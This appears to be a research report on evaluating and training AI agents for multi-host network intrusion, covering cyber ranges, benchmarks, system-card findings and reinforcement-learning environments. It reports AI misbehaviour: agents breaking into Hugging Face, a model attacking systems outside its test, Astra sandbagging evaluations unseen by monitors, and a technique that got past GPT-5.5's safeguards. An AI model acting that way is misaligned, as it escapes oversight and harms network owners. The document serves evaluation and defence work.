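The length of the runs gives some idea of how much difference a response team might have made. At the median speed, an attack with GPT-6.2 Astra that began at six in the evening would be over by about 9:30 the next morning, before a team working office hours had got far with the night's alerts. An attack with GPT-6 Astra that began on a Monday evening would last until Wednesday lunchtime. A team on duty around the clock would have had hours to act in either case. But the agents in these runs had no reason to hide. An agent trying to stay unnoticed might work more slowly, and the test cannot show whether it would succeed.

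AISI had also switched off Credential Guard and related Windows protections. How much this helped the agents depends on whether their successful routes used login secrets taken from memory. If so, the agents might have needed a different route on a company's physical machines. AISI could check this by repeating a few runs on hardware that supports these protections.

The remaining caveats do not all point in the same direction.

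| Condition | Probable effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Patches from before September 2026 | Made success easier if an agent used a flaw that Microsoft or others had since fixed |
| A narrow objective | Made success easier, because an agent could stop before finding or removing any research |
| A small network | Made success easier, with fewer hosts to search |
| No old, neglected systems | Made success harder, because such systems often give attackers a way forward |
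| No real users | Unclear, since users leave credentials behind but may also report odd events |
| No cloud services | Unclear, since cloud attacks need partly different skills |
| No human help, and room for a better harness and a bigger budget | Made the score lower than the models' best |

Turning off the safeguards did not change the network, and the test does not measure how much protection they provide in the public versions of the models. According to Digital Watch, AISI's experts found one technique that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. GPT-5.5 is an earlier model, so this finding doesn't show that the Astra models' safeguards have the same weakness.

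The result supports the claim that both Astra models can repeatedly take control of a well-protected domain without human help. In the tests, they started without a login inside a small, hardened, on-premises Windows network, and nobody responded to the attack. Both models come from one company. AISI plans to test other developers' models, and until it does, the lack of results for them is not evidence of whether they could do the same.

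### How the NCSC read the result

In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), deputy chief technology officer Peter Haigh repeats AISI's caveats but considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

That judgement combines the range result with the NCSC's knowledge of how British organisations protect themselves, which AISI did not test. Infosecurity Magazine reports Haigh's view that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks. If so, a model that can defeat Zero Energy from the inside should be able to do the same to at least some weaker networks. The model would still have to get into the network, a stage the test skipped because of the router fault, and the organisation would have to be slow to respond. Haigh speaks only of a share of networks,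 so the judgement holds if some organisations have both weaknesses. That is plausible, but the test gives no basis for estimating how large the share is.

Haigh thinks the attacks would be detectable, according to Diario TI, though this helps only if defenders react in time. He recommends removing unnecessary internet connections and patching exposed systems within hours to make initial access harder. He also recommends continuous monitoring and a rehearsed plan for isolating machines, which would provide the response that Zero Energy lacked. He acknowledges that these measures are not new, but tells organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

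He also expects open-weight models with comparable abilities during 2027, based on a lag of four to six months. In July, AISI put the lag at four to seven months. That would mean comparable open-weight models between January and April 2027 if counted from GPT-6 Astra's release in September, or between mid-March and mid-June if counted from GPT-6.2 Astra's release in mid-November. The later dates seem safer for full intrusions, because GLM-5.2's lag was longest on the cyber range. Both estimates also assume that open-weight developers will keep up through a period of unusually fast progress, which AISI's July comparison could not establish.

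### Work by other institutes

In July 2026, CAISI and AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3. According to AISI's summary, the model trails the leading closed American models on cyber capability. This finding concerns cyber capability as a whole rather than performance on a named range. The other CAISI tests discussed earlier, Cybench and CVE-Bench, consist of separate challenges, so their results cannot show whether an agent could complete an intrusion across a network.

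The study by Lohrasbi and colleagues for Canada's AI safety institute involved several connected machines. Because it examined only the best runs, it supports conclusions about the kinds of mistakes agents make but not about how often an attack would succeed.

The US Department of Energy offers a tool called Stormbreaker for testing both defensive and offensive uses of AI systems in critical infrastructure. It has two main methods. In configuration transfer, evaluators change one or more components of a test, such as its instructions, tools or environment, and measure the effect. In limit discovery, they make a scenario harder in stages until the model fails.

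Both methods would suit the questions that Zero Energy leaves open. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which shows only that its limit lies beyond the network AISI built. Evaluators could run the model with the router fault present and then corrected, and with Credential Guard off and then on, keeping everything else the same. They could then add current patches, stricter firewalls and finally a response team until the agent began to fail.

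## Results from developers and universities

AISI keeps its ranges private, but researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in the US and Fudan University in China have published their ranges and the software to run them. Their results show that scores depend strongly on which tools an agent receives and what counts as a success. OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, mostly describes tests on single pieces of software.

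### The networks in MHBench

Carnegie Mellon's benchmark, MHBench, has 40 emulated networks and no defenders. Keane Lucas, one of the researchers behind it, works at Anthropic. According to *Incalmo*, the team designed ten of the networks by hand. One is a 50-host copy of the network of Equifax, a US credit agency, based on public reports. In 2017, attackers entered two of Equifax's web servers through a flaw that had been public for two months. They found unprotected passwords on one server and used them to copy data from 48 databases. The agent's task is to do the same on the copy.

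Another network is based on the Colonial Pipeline breach and other attacks on industrial systems. It has 45 hosts, and the agent must take control of 15 devices that operate physical equipment. Other networks have simpler layouts, such as a chain of 25 hosts in which each holds the login for another.

A program generated the other 30 networks. It creates two to four subnets of 7 to 15 hosts each, makes one subnet reachable from outside and connects the subnets at random. It then marks 30% of the internal hosts as objectives and places a known flaw or an exposed password at each step on the path there. A checker confirms that every objective has a valid path. Connected subnets let all traffic through, so an agent meets fewer barriers than in the pump firm's network, where the design server accepted connections from only one machine.

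### What Incalmo takes over from the model

The researchers first ran existing agents, including the original PentestGPT and the agent from Meta's CyberSecEval 3, a set of security tests, on the ten hand-designed networks. The only one to obtain anything was a plain agent with a command line and a prompt that the researchers had written with an expert at an AI company. It copied some data on two of the networks.

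Even this agent did badly, for several reasons found in its logs. On the two networks where it got furthest, between 47% and 90% of its commands had nothing to do with any route to the objective, depending on the model and the network. Many of the relevant commands contained mistakes. To control a captured host, the agent often repeated the original exploit instead of setting up a stable connection, and this method became less reliable with each additional host. Its record also filled up with useless output, including more than 30,000 characters of file paths from a single command in one run.

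The researchers built Incalmo to take these jobs away from the model. The model gives orders of five kinds:

- scan a network
- move to another host
- gain more rights on a host
- search a host for data and passwords
- copy data out

Ordinary software carries out the model's orders. When the model orders a move to another host, for example, the software looks up which known flaws could lead there, picks a suitable exploit from a library and installs a program that keeps the connection open. A database records everything the attack has revealed about the network, and another service uses it to work out possible routes. The model can query both, so it doesn't have to keep every detail in its own record.

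On the Equifax copy, Claude Sonnet 4 ordered a scan and took over one web server, which gave it no way further into the network. It then took over the other, where a search found the database passwords. The model never had to write an exploit or work out how to get the data past the internal barriers.

### Success on 37 of 40 networks

In the current version of the paper, Incalmo and the plain agent both use Sonnet 4 and get five attempts of up to 75 minutes on each network. Incalmo's successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15.

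| Result over five attempts | Incalmo | Plain agent |
|---|---|---|
| At least one objective in at least one attempt | 37 of 40 networks | 3 of 40 |
| At least one objective in every attempt | 28 | 0 |
| At least half of the objectives, all attempts combined | 21 | 0 |
| Every objective, all attempts combined | 9 | 0 |

The figure most people will quote, 37 of 40, comes from the most generous of these measures. Under that measure, an agent succeeds on a network with 48 objectives if it obtains one of them in one of five attempts. An agent with a 20% chance of obtaining at least one objective per attempt would pass about 67% of such networks. Even the bottom row combines objectives from different attempts, so Incalmo obtained every objective in a single run on at most nine networks.

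The gap between the two columns is still far too large for the measure to explain, and other tests show its source. Incalmo worked with all ten models the researchers tried, including small ones, and succeeded on six to nine of the ten hand-designed networks. With Incalmo, the small model Haiku 3.5 copied every database on the Equifax network, while the plain agent with the stronger Sonnet 4 copied a single file. When the researchers replaced the five orders with 19 ready-made low-level actions, no model succeeded on any of the ten networks, even though the models could still query the database and the route finder.

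The researchers also tried using agents based on Sonnet 3.5 to carry out the orders. The attack failed on all three networks tested when these agents handled all five kinds of order, but succeeded on all three when they handled only the order to move between hosts. The agents could therefore do some parts of the work, but errors in several parts at once made the attack fail. However, they had only ten interactions per order, which is few for an exploit that needs repairs.

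The results on the 37 networks are therefore better evidence about the combination of planner and software than about Sonnet 4 alone. The same team also chose the weaknesses in the networks and wrote Incalmo's library of exploits. Incalmo found nothing on the live university network that Lin and colleagues tested, where nobody had matched the weaknesses to the exploits.

Incalmo failed on three MHBench networks that required scans from both outside and inside, apparently because the model failed to account for the possibility that the two scans could give different results. On other networks it stopped after one objective, although the route finder could have shown it more.

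### Later Claude models without that help

Newer Claude models have gone much further with general-purpose harnesses. Claude Mythos Preview sometimes finished The Last Ones, AISI's range simulating an undefended company network, and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes took over all of GOAD's domains. In both tests, the model had to choose and write its own commands.

Neither test used MHBench, so the results don't show how many of its 40 networks a current Claude model could enter with only a command line. Anyone with a suitable server could find out, because the networks are public. At the researchers' upper estimate of $15 an attempt, five attempts on each network would cost $3,000. Testing current models may cost more. MHBench may also be in their training data, a problem the researchers expected, and they suggested keeping some networks back for later tests.

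### AgentCyberRange: 113 decoys among 156 hosts

Fudan University's benchmark, AgentCyberRange, came out in June 2026. One part has 110 flaws in 15 separate web applications, and the other has eight ranges with 156 hosts in total. Only 43 of those hosts are on a route the designers planned, and the other 113 (72%) are decoys or supporting services. A typical range has about 20 hosts in three to seven subnets, and only a few hosts connect one subnet to the next.

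Some ranges also include defenses and other obstacles that MHBench lacks. Certain hosts restart at intervals, so an agent loses access to them unless it has prepared a way back in. Others run anti-virus software or are honeypots, machines set up to attract and expose attackers. In some ranges, an AI agent acts as a defender and reacts to repeated failed logins and noisy scans.

Liu and colleagues ran six combinations of model and harness three times on each range, with limits of 500 steps and two hours. In the basic test, the agent gets only the addresses of the entry points. With detailed hints, it also gets a map of the subnets and a list of weaknesses.

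| Model and harness | Average of three runs | Three runs combined | Average with detailed hints | Average time without hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 31.7% | 43.9% | 46.3% | 85 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 15.0% | 22.0% | 30.1% | 92 minutes |
| Qwen 3.7 Max, Qwen Code | 13.0% | 19.5% | 17.9% | 90 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, Claude Code | 12.2% | 19.5% | 16.2% | 81 minutes |
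| GLM-5.1, Claude Code | 11.4% | 19.5% | 14.7% | 111 minutes |
| Kimi 2.6, Kimi Code | 5.7% | 12.2% | 13.0% | 104 minutes |

These percentages are shares of hosts, not of finished ranges. The single-run scores are all multiples of 1/41, so the scoring apparently covers 41 targets, fewer than the 43 hosts on the planned routes. GPT-5.5's 31.7% would then be 13 of 41. The best agents took over nearly everything on some ranges but got no further than the entry point on others.

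To claim a host, the agent has to leave a file with a set name on it. If the task includes gaining administrator rights, the file must be in a folder that only an administrator can write to. A separate program looks for these files at regular intervals. This check works whichever route the agent took, and it doesn't rely on the agent's own report. But it proves only that the agent could write a file on the host, which some flaws allow without giving any further control. It also doesn't count useful discoveries, such as a password that the agent found but never used.

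### Where the agents lost their way

A map of the network hardly helped. GPT-5.5 averaged 32.5% with only a map and 31.7% without one, while Opus 4.7 fell from 15.0% to 10.6%. Only the list of weaknesses raised their scores substantially. Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern on generated networks, where Kimi K3's score rose only when it was given the targets' flaws. Agents seem to have more trouble identifying which hosts are worth attacking than finding the hosts.

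The logs support this. Agents spent many steps on hosts with no exploitable weakness, whereas an experienced tester would have ranked the hosts by the services they ran and what they might lead to. The agents also tended to move on from a captured host without searching it properly. In one task, they took over a company's wiki but missed the passwords in it. Liu and colleagues ran PentestGPT v2 on cases where the other agents had failed, and it failed too, although its separate memory for passwords had helped it on GOAD.

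GPT-5.5's best work was much better than its average. In one run on a defended range, it broke into a reporting program, became administrator and found a website's login in a local database. It used a relay to enter the second segment, where the login helped it take over the website's server, and from there it reached a third segment. It then failed to find the credentials for the last server it needed.

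Results also varied a lot between runs. In one run, GPT-5.5 tried a standard attack tool on a message server and failed. In another, it wrote its own exploit for the same server and succeeded. Over three runs it took 18 different targets but averaged 13 per run, so a typical run missed five that the model took in other runs.

Anti-virus software didn't stop the agents for long. When it deleted a program that an agent had planted to control a server, the agent altered the program and quickly regained its foothold. But agents repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs, and Liu and colleagues conclude that stealth remains a challenge for current agents. The instructions may be partly responsible, because they gave agents little reason to avoid detection. They told agents to "iterate aggressively" and explained that taking many hosts usually scores better than taking full control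 of one.

### Limits and exclusions

Two hours is a short limit for this kind of work. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's successful runs typically took more than 40 hours. GLM-5.1 used 111 of its 120 minutes on average, so the limit must have cut off many of its runs or nearly done so. Its low score may also partly reflect a slow connection to the model. GPT-5.5 used less time per run, but it might also have taken over more hosts with a longer limit.

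Liu and colleagues excluded 12 runs because Opus 4.7 refused to continue. The model had 24 runs at each of three levels of help, and the same note about the 12 refusals appears with both the results without hints and the results for all levels. The excluded runs could therefore be anything from a sixth of all its runs to half of those without hints. If the model refused mostly on the harder ranges, excluding those runs made its results look better.

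The benchmark also has no Windows domains, which are central to GOAD and Zero Energy. It leaves out phishing and attacks through a software supplier. A good score would therefore show skill at moving through networks of Linux services, and GPT-5.5's modest score is weak evidence of how it would handle Active Directory.

### CAIBench and its makers' own model

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* is broader than either university benchmark. Besides its small container-based ranges, it includes separate challenges, contests in which agents attack and defend at the same time, questions testing security knowledge, and tests of how models handle personal data. Models answered about 70% of the knowledge questions correctly but succeeded in only 20% to 40% of the attack-and-defence contests and 22% of the challenges involving robots. Choosing the right harness for a model improved contest results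 by a factor of up to 2.6.

None of those headline figures measures performance on the ranges. The contests most resemble the ranges, but each team defends known services and attacks the same services on the other side, so an agent has much less to discover than on an unfamiliar network. The gap between the quiz and contest results supports the general point that an agent's knowledge of attacks is a poor predictor of its ability to carry them out.

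The benchmark comes from Alias Robotics, which tests its own model alongside its competitors' and also makes CAI, the software that runs the agents. The company chose the tasks, the harness and the scoring, and its model may have had more exposure to all three, though this doesn't invalidate the results. On an outside benchmark, MHBench, CAI with Sonnet 4 was among the agents that obtained nothing on the ten hand-designed networks. In one attempt it found the outer web servers, tried three unrelated exploits and stopped. This was an early version of CAI with a model that is now old, so the result is weak evidence about the company's current products, but it does show that strong results on a maker's own benchmark may not carry over to someone else's networks.

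### What OpenAI tested before calling Astra Critical

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's abilities and risks, describes many cyber tests, but none of those OpenAI ran itself used a network range. OpenAI retired two older tests it had used to assess the High level, a set of internal CTF challenges and CVE-Bench, because newer models had become too good at them. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026.

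The replacements are much harder, but each still presents the model with a single program or component. In Sandbox Bench, for example, the model attacks the kind of software that could help confine an AI agent, such as programs that filter outgoing connections. Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. Within four attempts, Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks and Sol solved 68.7%.

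Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, where the model turns known browser flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspects that memory inflated this result. On one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled and used a different one from the same software. OpenAI therefore built a version of ExploitBench with 20 flaws published after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol on it, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. MHBench and AgentCyberRange also contain publicly known flaws, so an agent could rely on memory there too.

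OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system. They monitored it for safety and checked the results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer it away from dead ends. Astra could use the internet and up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. It broke out of the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the browser version they had given it lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that release. Its attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

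These tests show that Astra can work alone for more than a day on a difficult problem, which a network intrusion also requires. But a browser has no employee passwords to match with machines and no firewalls to relay through, so OpenAI's own tests are relevant to the exploit condition of the Critical level, not the attack condition.

OpenAI also tested whether its models would attack the systems around a test instead of doing the task, as its agents had done in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face. It took the hardest tasks from the same test, ExploitGym, and added tempting systems nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, tried to get into them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI warns that an absence of failures in such tests does not show that a model will behave reliably elsewhere, partly because it may recognise that it is being tested.

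OpenAI also found that Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without its monitors detecting it. This happened mainly in experiments that instructed the model to hide what it was doing, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that Astra breaks rules less often than Sol. Even so, to rule out a capability based on a failed range test, evaluators would need some reason to believe the model was trying.

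### Irregular's results for Astra

The system card's evidence on multi-stage attacks comes from Irregular, whose CyScenarioBench has ten long attack scenarios.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| CyScenarioBench, scenarios solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Short tasks: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
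| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

The 100% score for network attack simulation comes from short, clearly defined tasks. Sol had already come close to the maximum, so these tasks could hardly show how much better Astra is. CyScenarioBench is closer to a test of a full intrusion. If every scenario has equal weight, Astra succeeded in about 66% of its attempts on the nine scenarios it could solve, and Sol in 45% on its six. Astra solved more scenarios and was more reliable on those it could solve, although ten scenarios are a small sample.

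Performance on evasion hardly changed. Astra solved 20 of the 22 short challenges at least once, and since it never failed in the other two categories, both unsolved challenges must have been about evasion. An agent can apparently get much better at breaking in without getting better at staying hidden. Astra's success on Zero Energy, where nobody responded to alerts, may therefore not carry over to a network that a security team is watching, although the short challenges don't show how often the team would catch it during a long intrusion.

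On FrontierCyber, Irregular's set of real software and devices, Astra scored 63% on the easy challenges, 30% on the medium ones and 39% on the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Irregular labeled the challenges by expected difficulty, but the labels are an unreliable guide to how hard they are for these models, since Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. The top category is an exception, as neither model solved any of its seven challenges. Those failures are consistent with Irregular's finding that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, but that finding concerns individual products and predates AISI's result on a hardened network.

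### Google DeepMind and Meta

*Incalmo* cites Meta's CyberSecEval 3 and a 2025 evaluation framework from Google DeepMind among tests consisting of challenges and attacks on single hosts. The tests in Meta's 2026 report on its Code World Model also used single machines, from Hack The Box. Results like these show whether a model can exploit a server, but not whether it can then move to another.

Outside groups have run Google's and Meta's models on networks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using the Carnegie Mellon researchers' plain agent, copied some of the data on one of the ten hand-designed MHBench networks. In Booz Allen's more recent ranking, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 took control of the domain at least once. Google's Gemini 3.8 refused to attack in parts of that test, so its result is a poor measure of what the model could do without its safeguards.

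### Why one scale does not fit

According to Digital Watch, GPT-5.5 finished AISI's range The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts (20%). It averaged 31.7% on AgentCyberRange. These scores don't show that AgentCyberRange is the easier test, because the first is the share of attempts that completed the intrusion and the second is a share of hosts.

| Test | What earns credit | How attempts combine | Limit per attempt |
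|---|---|---|---|
| MHBench | Any one of 2 to 48 objectives | Success in any of five | 75 minutes |
| AgentCyberRange | Each host taken | Average of three | 500 steps and two hours |
| CyScenarioBench | A solved scenario | Average success rate | Not stated |
| The Last Ones | All 32 steps | Share of runs finished | 100 million tokens |

The same runs can produce different scores, depending on the measure. Suppose an agent attacks the pump firm's network five times, and the planned route has four hosts. It takes over all four in one run, two in each of two runs, and only the web server in each of the other two. It has completed the route in one run of five, or 20%, and taken over 10 of a possible 20 hosts, or 50%. If the designers had marked the file server as an objective, MHBench's main measure would count the network as a success, or 100%.

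Converting the scores to one measure would not make them comparable, because the tasks differ as well. Incalmo supplies working exploits, while AgentCyberRange's agents often have to write their own. A single web server on AgentCyberRange may be harder to compromise than several databases on MHBench that share a password. The networks also differ in their operating systems, their defences and the share of hosts that don't help an attacker advance, and nobody knows how much each of these differences affects the scores.

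Model rankings may be more consistent across tests than scores. GPT-5.5 did about twice as well as Claude Opus 4.7 on AgentCyberRange, and it was also well ahead on AISI's expert-level single tasks. But the two models used different harnesses on AgentCyberRange, and Incalmo's results show that a harness can matter more than the model.

Evaluators could compare the benchmarks properly by running the same few agents on all of them, with the same harness and token budget, and counting both the hosts compromised and the runs completed. They could do this today for MHBench and AgentCyberRange, which are public. AISI or Irregular would have to run the agents on their own private tests, but they could publish the scores without revealing the networks.

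## Training attack agents inside ranges

A range that resets itself and scores runs automatically has most of what is needed to train an attack agent. Researchers were training such agents on model computer networks several years before language models could use a command line. Those agents often learned to attack one network well but learned little that applied to others, and developers who train language models on ranges face the same risk.

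### A network as a learning environment

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually comes to prefer actions that lead to more reward. To train an attacker this way, designers have to define:

- *State:* everything that is true of the network at one moment, including which hosts exist, what they run and which ones the attacker controls.
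- *Observation:* the part of the state that the agent has discovered so far.
- *Actions:* what the agent can do, such as scanning a host or trying a known exploit on it.
- *Reward:* the points the agent gains or loses after each action.
- *Episode:* one attempt, which ends when the agent stops or reaches a limit.
- *Reset:* the return to a starting state, on the same network or a new one.

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action based on its observations. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward of an episode, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where T is the number of actions. Many methods also multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1, so that succeeding earlier gives a higher total.

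Suppose a network has a web server, a print server and a design server that holds drawings. At first the agent sees only the web server, which it can take over in two actions. One scan from there reveals the other two hosts. The agent can then take over the print server in two actions and the design server in eight. The table gives the total reward for four ways of attacking, without the γ adjustment.

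| What the agent takes | Actions | +10 per new host, −1 per action | +10 per new host, −2 per action | +30 for the design server only, −1 per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web server | 2 | 8 | 6 | −2 |
| Web and print servers | 5 | 15 | **10** | −5 |
| Web and design servers | 11 | 9 | −2 | **19** |
| All three | 13 | **17** | 4 | 17 |

If the agent earns 10 points per host and loses 1 point per action, it scores highest by taking every host. If it loses 2 points per action, taking the design server loses 16 points and earns 10, so the agent learns to stop at the print server and never gets the drawings. If only the design server earns a reward, the agent learns to skip the print server.

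That last scheme matches the objective best, but the agent receives no reward until it has taken the design server, and an agent that starts by acting at random may never do so. In *Proving the Utility of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity Simulations*, a conventional learning agent trained for 15 to 29 minutes on each network. It failed to find a good route in four of the five generated networks, which the paper attributes to sparse rewards.

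Rewarding intermediate steps helps, but the agent can exploit a badly designed reward. If the designers accidentally reward every takeover instead of only the first takeover of each host, the agent can take over the web server repeatedly, earning 200 points in a 50-action episode without exploring the rest of the network.

### Millions of cheap episodes

NASim, which appeared in 2019, was one of the first simulators for training attackers, according to *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Penetration Testing* (2024). Microsoft's CyberBattleSim represents a network as a graph of hosts. Its attacker has three kinds of action, according to *The MAL Simulator* (2026): exploiting a weakness on a host it already controls, exploiting one on another host, and connecting to a host. *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) says the defences are fixed settings, so no defender reacts to the attack.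 CybORG is mainly for training defenders. *Automated Cyber Defence* (2023) describes it as a set of states in which an action works only if certain conditions hold.

Researchers used such simplified models because learning from scratch takes an enormous number of attempts. *NASimEmu*, which extends NASim, ran 256 simulated networks in parallel on two processor cores and completed about 41 million actions in 20 hours. If each action took ten seconds on real machines, the same training would take about 13 years on one network, not counting resets.

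The speed comes from leaving out details of real attacks. In *NASimEmu*'s simulator, an exploit works whenever the right service is running, and the attacker cannot collect or use passwords. An agent trained there could not have learned to carry out the pump firm intrusion, which depended on finding out where each login worked.

A second problem is that agents can memorise the network they train on. Many researchers trained and tested agents on the same fixed network, and *Mind the Gap* (2024) notes that even a slight change could then require retraining. NASimEmu varies the networks and shuffles the hosts' numbering at the start of each episode. Its researchers compared an agent that had separate parameters for each position in a list of up to 30 hosts with one that applied the same parameters to every host. The two did about equally well on the kinds of network they had trained on, but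 the second did better on new layouts, with about 6% as many parameters.

### From simulation to real software

Some projects pair a simulator with an emulated network that accepts the same actions. PenGym, for example, carries out NASim's actions on virtual machines. *CyGIL* (2021) describes an early environment for training agents on an emulated network, and *Unified Emulation-Simulation Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Agents* (2023) adds a simulator that mirrors it. CybORG's developers also announced an emulator. *Automated Cyber Defence* calls it closed source, while *NASimEmu* reports that the developers never published it and confirmed that they had stopped working on it.

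NASimEmu turns each action into a command for a standard attack tool and converts the tool's output back into the rows of numbers the agent expects. The agent successfully attacked the emulated network in a single run, which is not enough to give a success rate. A failed action left the agent's observation unchanged, so it recovered from failures only by repeating the same action. Repeating works when a connection drops briefly, but the agent would probably have kept trying an exploit that could never work.

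In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) trained agents in one simulator, CyberWheel, and tested them in another, NetSecGame, without further training.

| How the agent's observations and actions carried over | Wins in CyberWheel | Wins in NetSecGame |
|---|---|---|
| Matched by position only | 21.7% | 13.5% |
| Translated into shared stages of an attack | 99.1% | 47.4% |
| Translated, then processed to hide which simulator they came from | 60.5% | 45.2% |

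Even with a good translation, the agent's success rate fell by more than half. The gap in the bottom row is smaller because the agent did much worse in its original simulator, not because it did better in the new one, though Saika and colleagues present the smaller gap as progress. The extra processing was far more useful on CyberBattleSim, where the agent won all 20 episodes with it and none without it, but that test used only one network, a simple chain of hosts.

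Their test on emulated machines compares how often agents used each type of action, so it doesn't measure a loss of this kind. The transferred agents' mix of actions was closer than the original agent's to that of an agent made for the emulator, but two agents can use the same mix in a different order and get very different results. Saika and colleagues leave direct emulation to future work and expect problems from mismatched software versions, delayed results and services that behave unpredictably. The Swedish study of automated defenders, *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, did test simulator-trained agents on an emulated range, but *The MAL Simulator* finds little precedent for such tests. How much an attacker typically loses in moving from simulation to emulation is therefore still largely unmeasured.

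### What language models changed

An agent trained in a simulator has to learn that scanning is useful. A language model has already been trained on tool manuals and descriptions of attacks, so it needs far fewer examples. It also writes ordinary commands, so it can practise directly on real software, and designers don't have to represent the network as numbers.

However, each attempt takes much longer. A thousand attempts as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would take about 640 days on one copy of the range. This is probably one reason most published training uses short challenges.

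*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) describes the simplest method. Two existing models attempted CTF challenges in containers, and the researchers kept 486 transcripts of successful attempts at 274 challenges. They then trained Qwen3 models of three sizes to imitate those transcripts. On three separate sets of challenges, scores rose by up to 11.6 percentage points.

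*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo et al., 2026) trained agents without using the challenges. Language models generated the transcripts, including the machines' output, and training on 9,464 of them raised scores on the same three sets by up to 13.1 points. The best model, with 32 billion parameters, matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was already old by then.

Agents can also learn from human solutions. A study cited by He and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 1,000 walkthroughs. The trained model completed 72.72% of the practice-style tasks in AutoPenBench, more than twice its previous score.

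A model trained only to imitate examples can't easily learn attacks that they don't contain. Developers therefore also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result of each attempt and training makes successful attempts more likely. *Pentest-R1* (2025) trains a model on expert walkthroughs, then has it practise in an interactive environment, partly so that it learns to recover from errors. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) trains a model to gain administrator rights on Linux machines.

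He and his colleagues say the main obstacle to this method is that success is rare. Suppose a model completes an intrusion in 1% of attempts, and training compares 16 attempts at a time. All 16 attempts fail in 85% of those groups, and the model learns nothing from them if it is rewarded only for full compromise. Partial rewards help here, as they did in the three-host example. The security company Dreadnode sells generated networks for training, and its guide *Training integration* describes rewards given step by step as an agent works towards control of a domain.

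The published gains are on CTF challenges and single machines, so they don't show that training helps a model get through an unfamiliar network, where agents can fail in other ways. On the generated networks of Jiang and colleagues, between 24.5% and 47.0% of the runs that gained a foothold failed at a later host. Those networks would suit a direct test because resetting and scoring are automated. Researchers could train a model on some of the 287 routes and test it on routes that use none of the same weaknesses.

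### What developers disclose

Public accounts give more detail on how developers contain training than on which attacks their models practise. OpenAI's models clearly do some security work during development. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company applied its strictest controls to Astra and "other cyber-related workloads". Outsiders can't tell from this how much of that work was training, or whether any of it ran on networks of several hosts.

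Suppliers' claims suggest a market for training environments. Bugcrowd (2026) says that leading language-model developers, which it does not name, already use its collection of hundreds of thousands of them. Each consists of real open-source software with a known flaw, so the collection teaches models to find, exploit and fix flaws, not to move through a network. Cloud Range sells one product for both testing agents and training them, including on offensive tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Cloud Range launches AI Validation Range to safely test and secure AI* (2026).

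SpecterOps helped build AISI's ranges, and its *Introducing GhostWorks* (2026) also lists work with OpenAI, including adversarial testing and "advanced skills training". This is not evidence that OpenAI trained a model on SpecterOps' ranges. But the company's scenarios draw on its consultants' past work, so ranges built for different customers could use the same techniques even if they have no machines in common.

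### Training on something like the test

A model that has practised on a similar range may score well without being able to do much elsewhere. The drop from 99.1% to 47.4% in Saika and colleagues' experiment shows how large the difference can be, at least for small agents trained from scratch. A language model has more general knowledge, so its performance may drop less.

Keeping the test networks out of training is not enough, because the model may still have practised the routes through them. The generator in the earlier pump firm example produces 480 networks from only eight routes. If a developer trained a model on 400 of these networks, chosen at random, it would almost certainly have practised all eight routes before being tested on the other 80. The developer could get a better test by training the model on the 240 networks without the staff wiki's weakness and testing it on the 240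 with it. The model would then have to attack a service it had never practised on, though still in a familiar layout.

A Stanford student project by Li trains an agent on Cybench, one of the three challenge sets that CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero use only for testing. The agent's later scores on those challenges would be weak evidence of its general ability.

The model may also learn bad habits from its own successes. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* points out that CTF-Dojo accepted any transcript that produced the flag, without checking how the agent got it. If the agent found the flag in a leftover file, training on that transcript would teach the model to look for leftover files, and the model might then do well on any range with the same fault.

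Some successes still matter when the test ranges overlap with the training ranges, because real companies have many of the same badly configured accounts and permissions as ranges do. A model that has practised on these may be no better at discovering new kinds of weakness, but it could still be dangerous to those companies. To judge that danger, evaluators need to test the model on networks that resemble the companies', whether or not it has practised on similar ones.

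### When the range creates the ability

A realistic range built to test whether models can attack a company can also be used to train them to do so. This training doesn't require many transcripts. CTF-Dojo used 486, and the 600 runs in the earlier cost example would produce that many successes if the agents solved the range 81% of the time. Evaluators should therefore protect transcripts of successful attacks as carefully as the range's solution.

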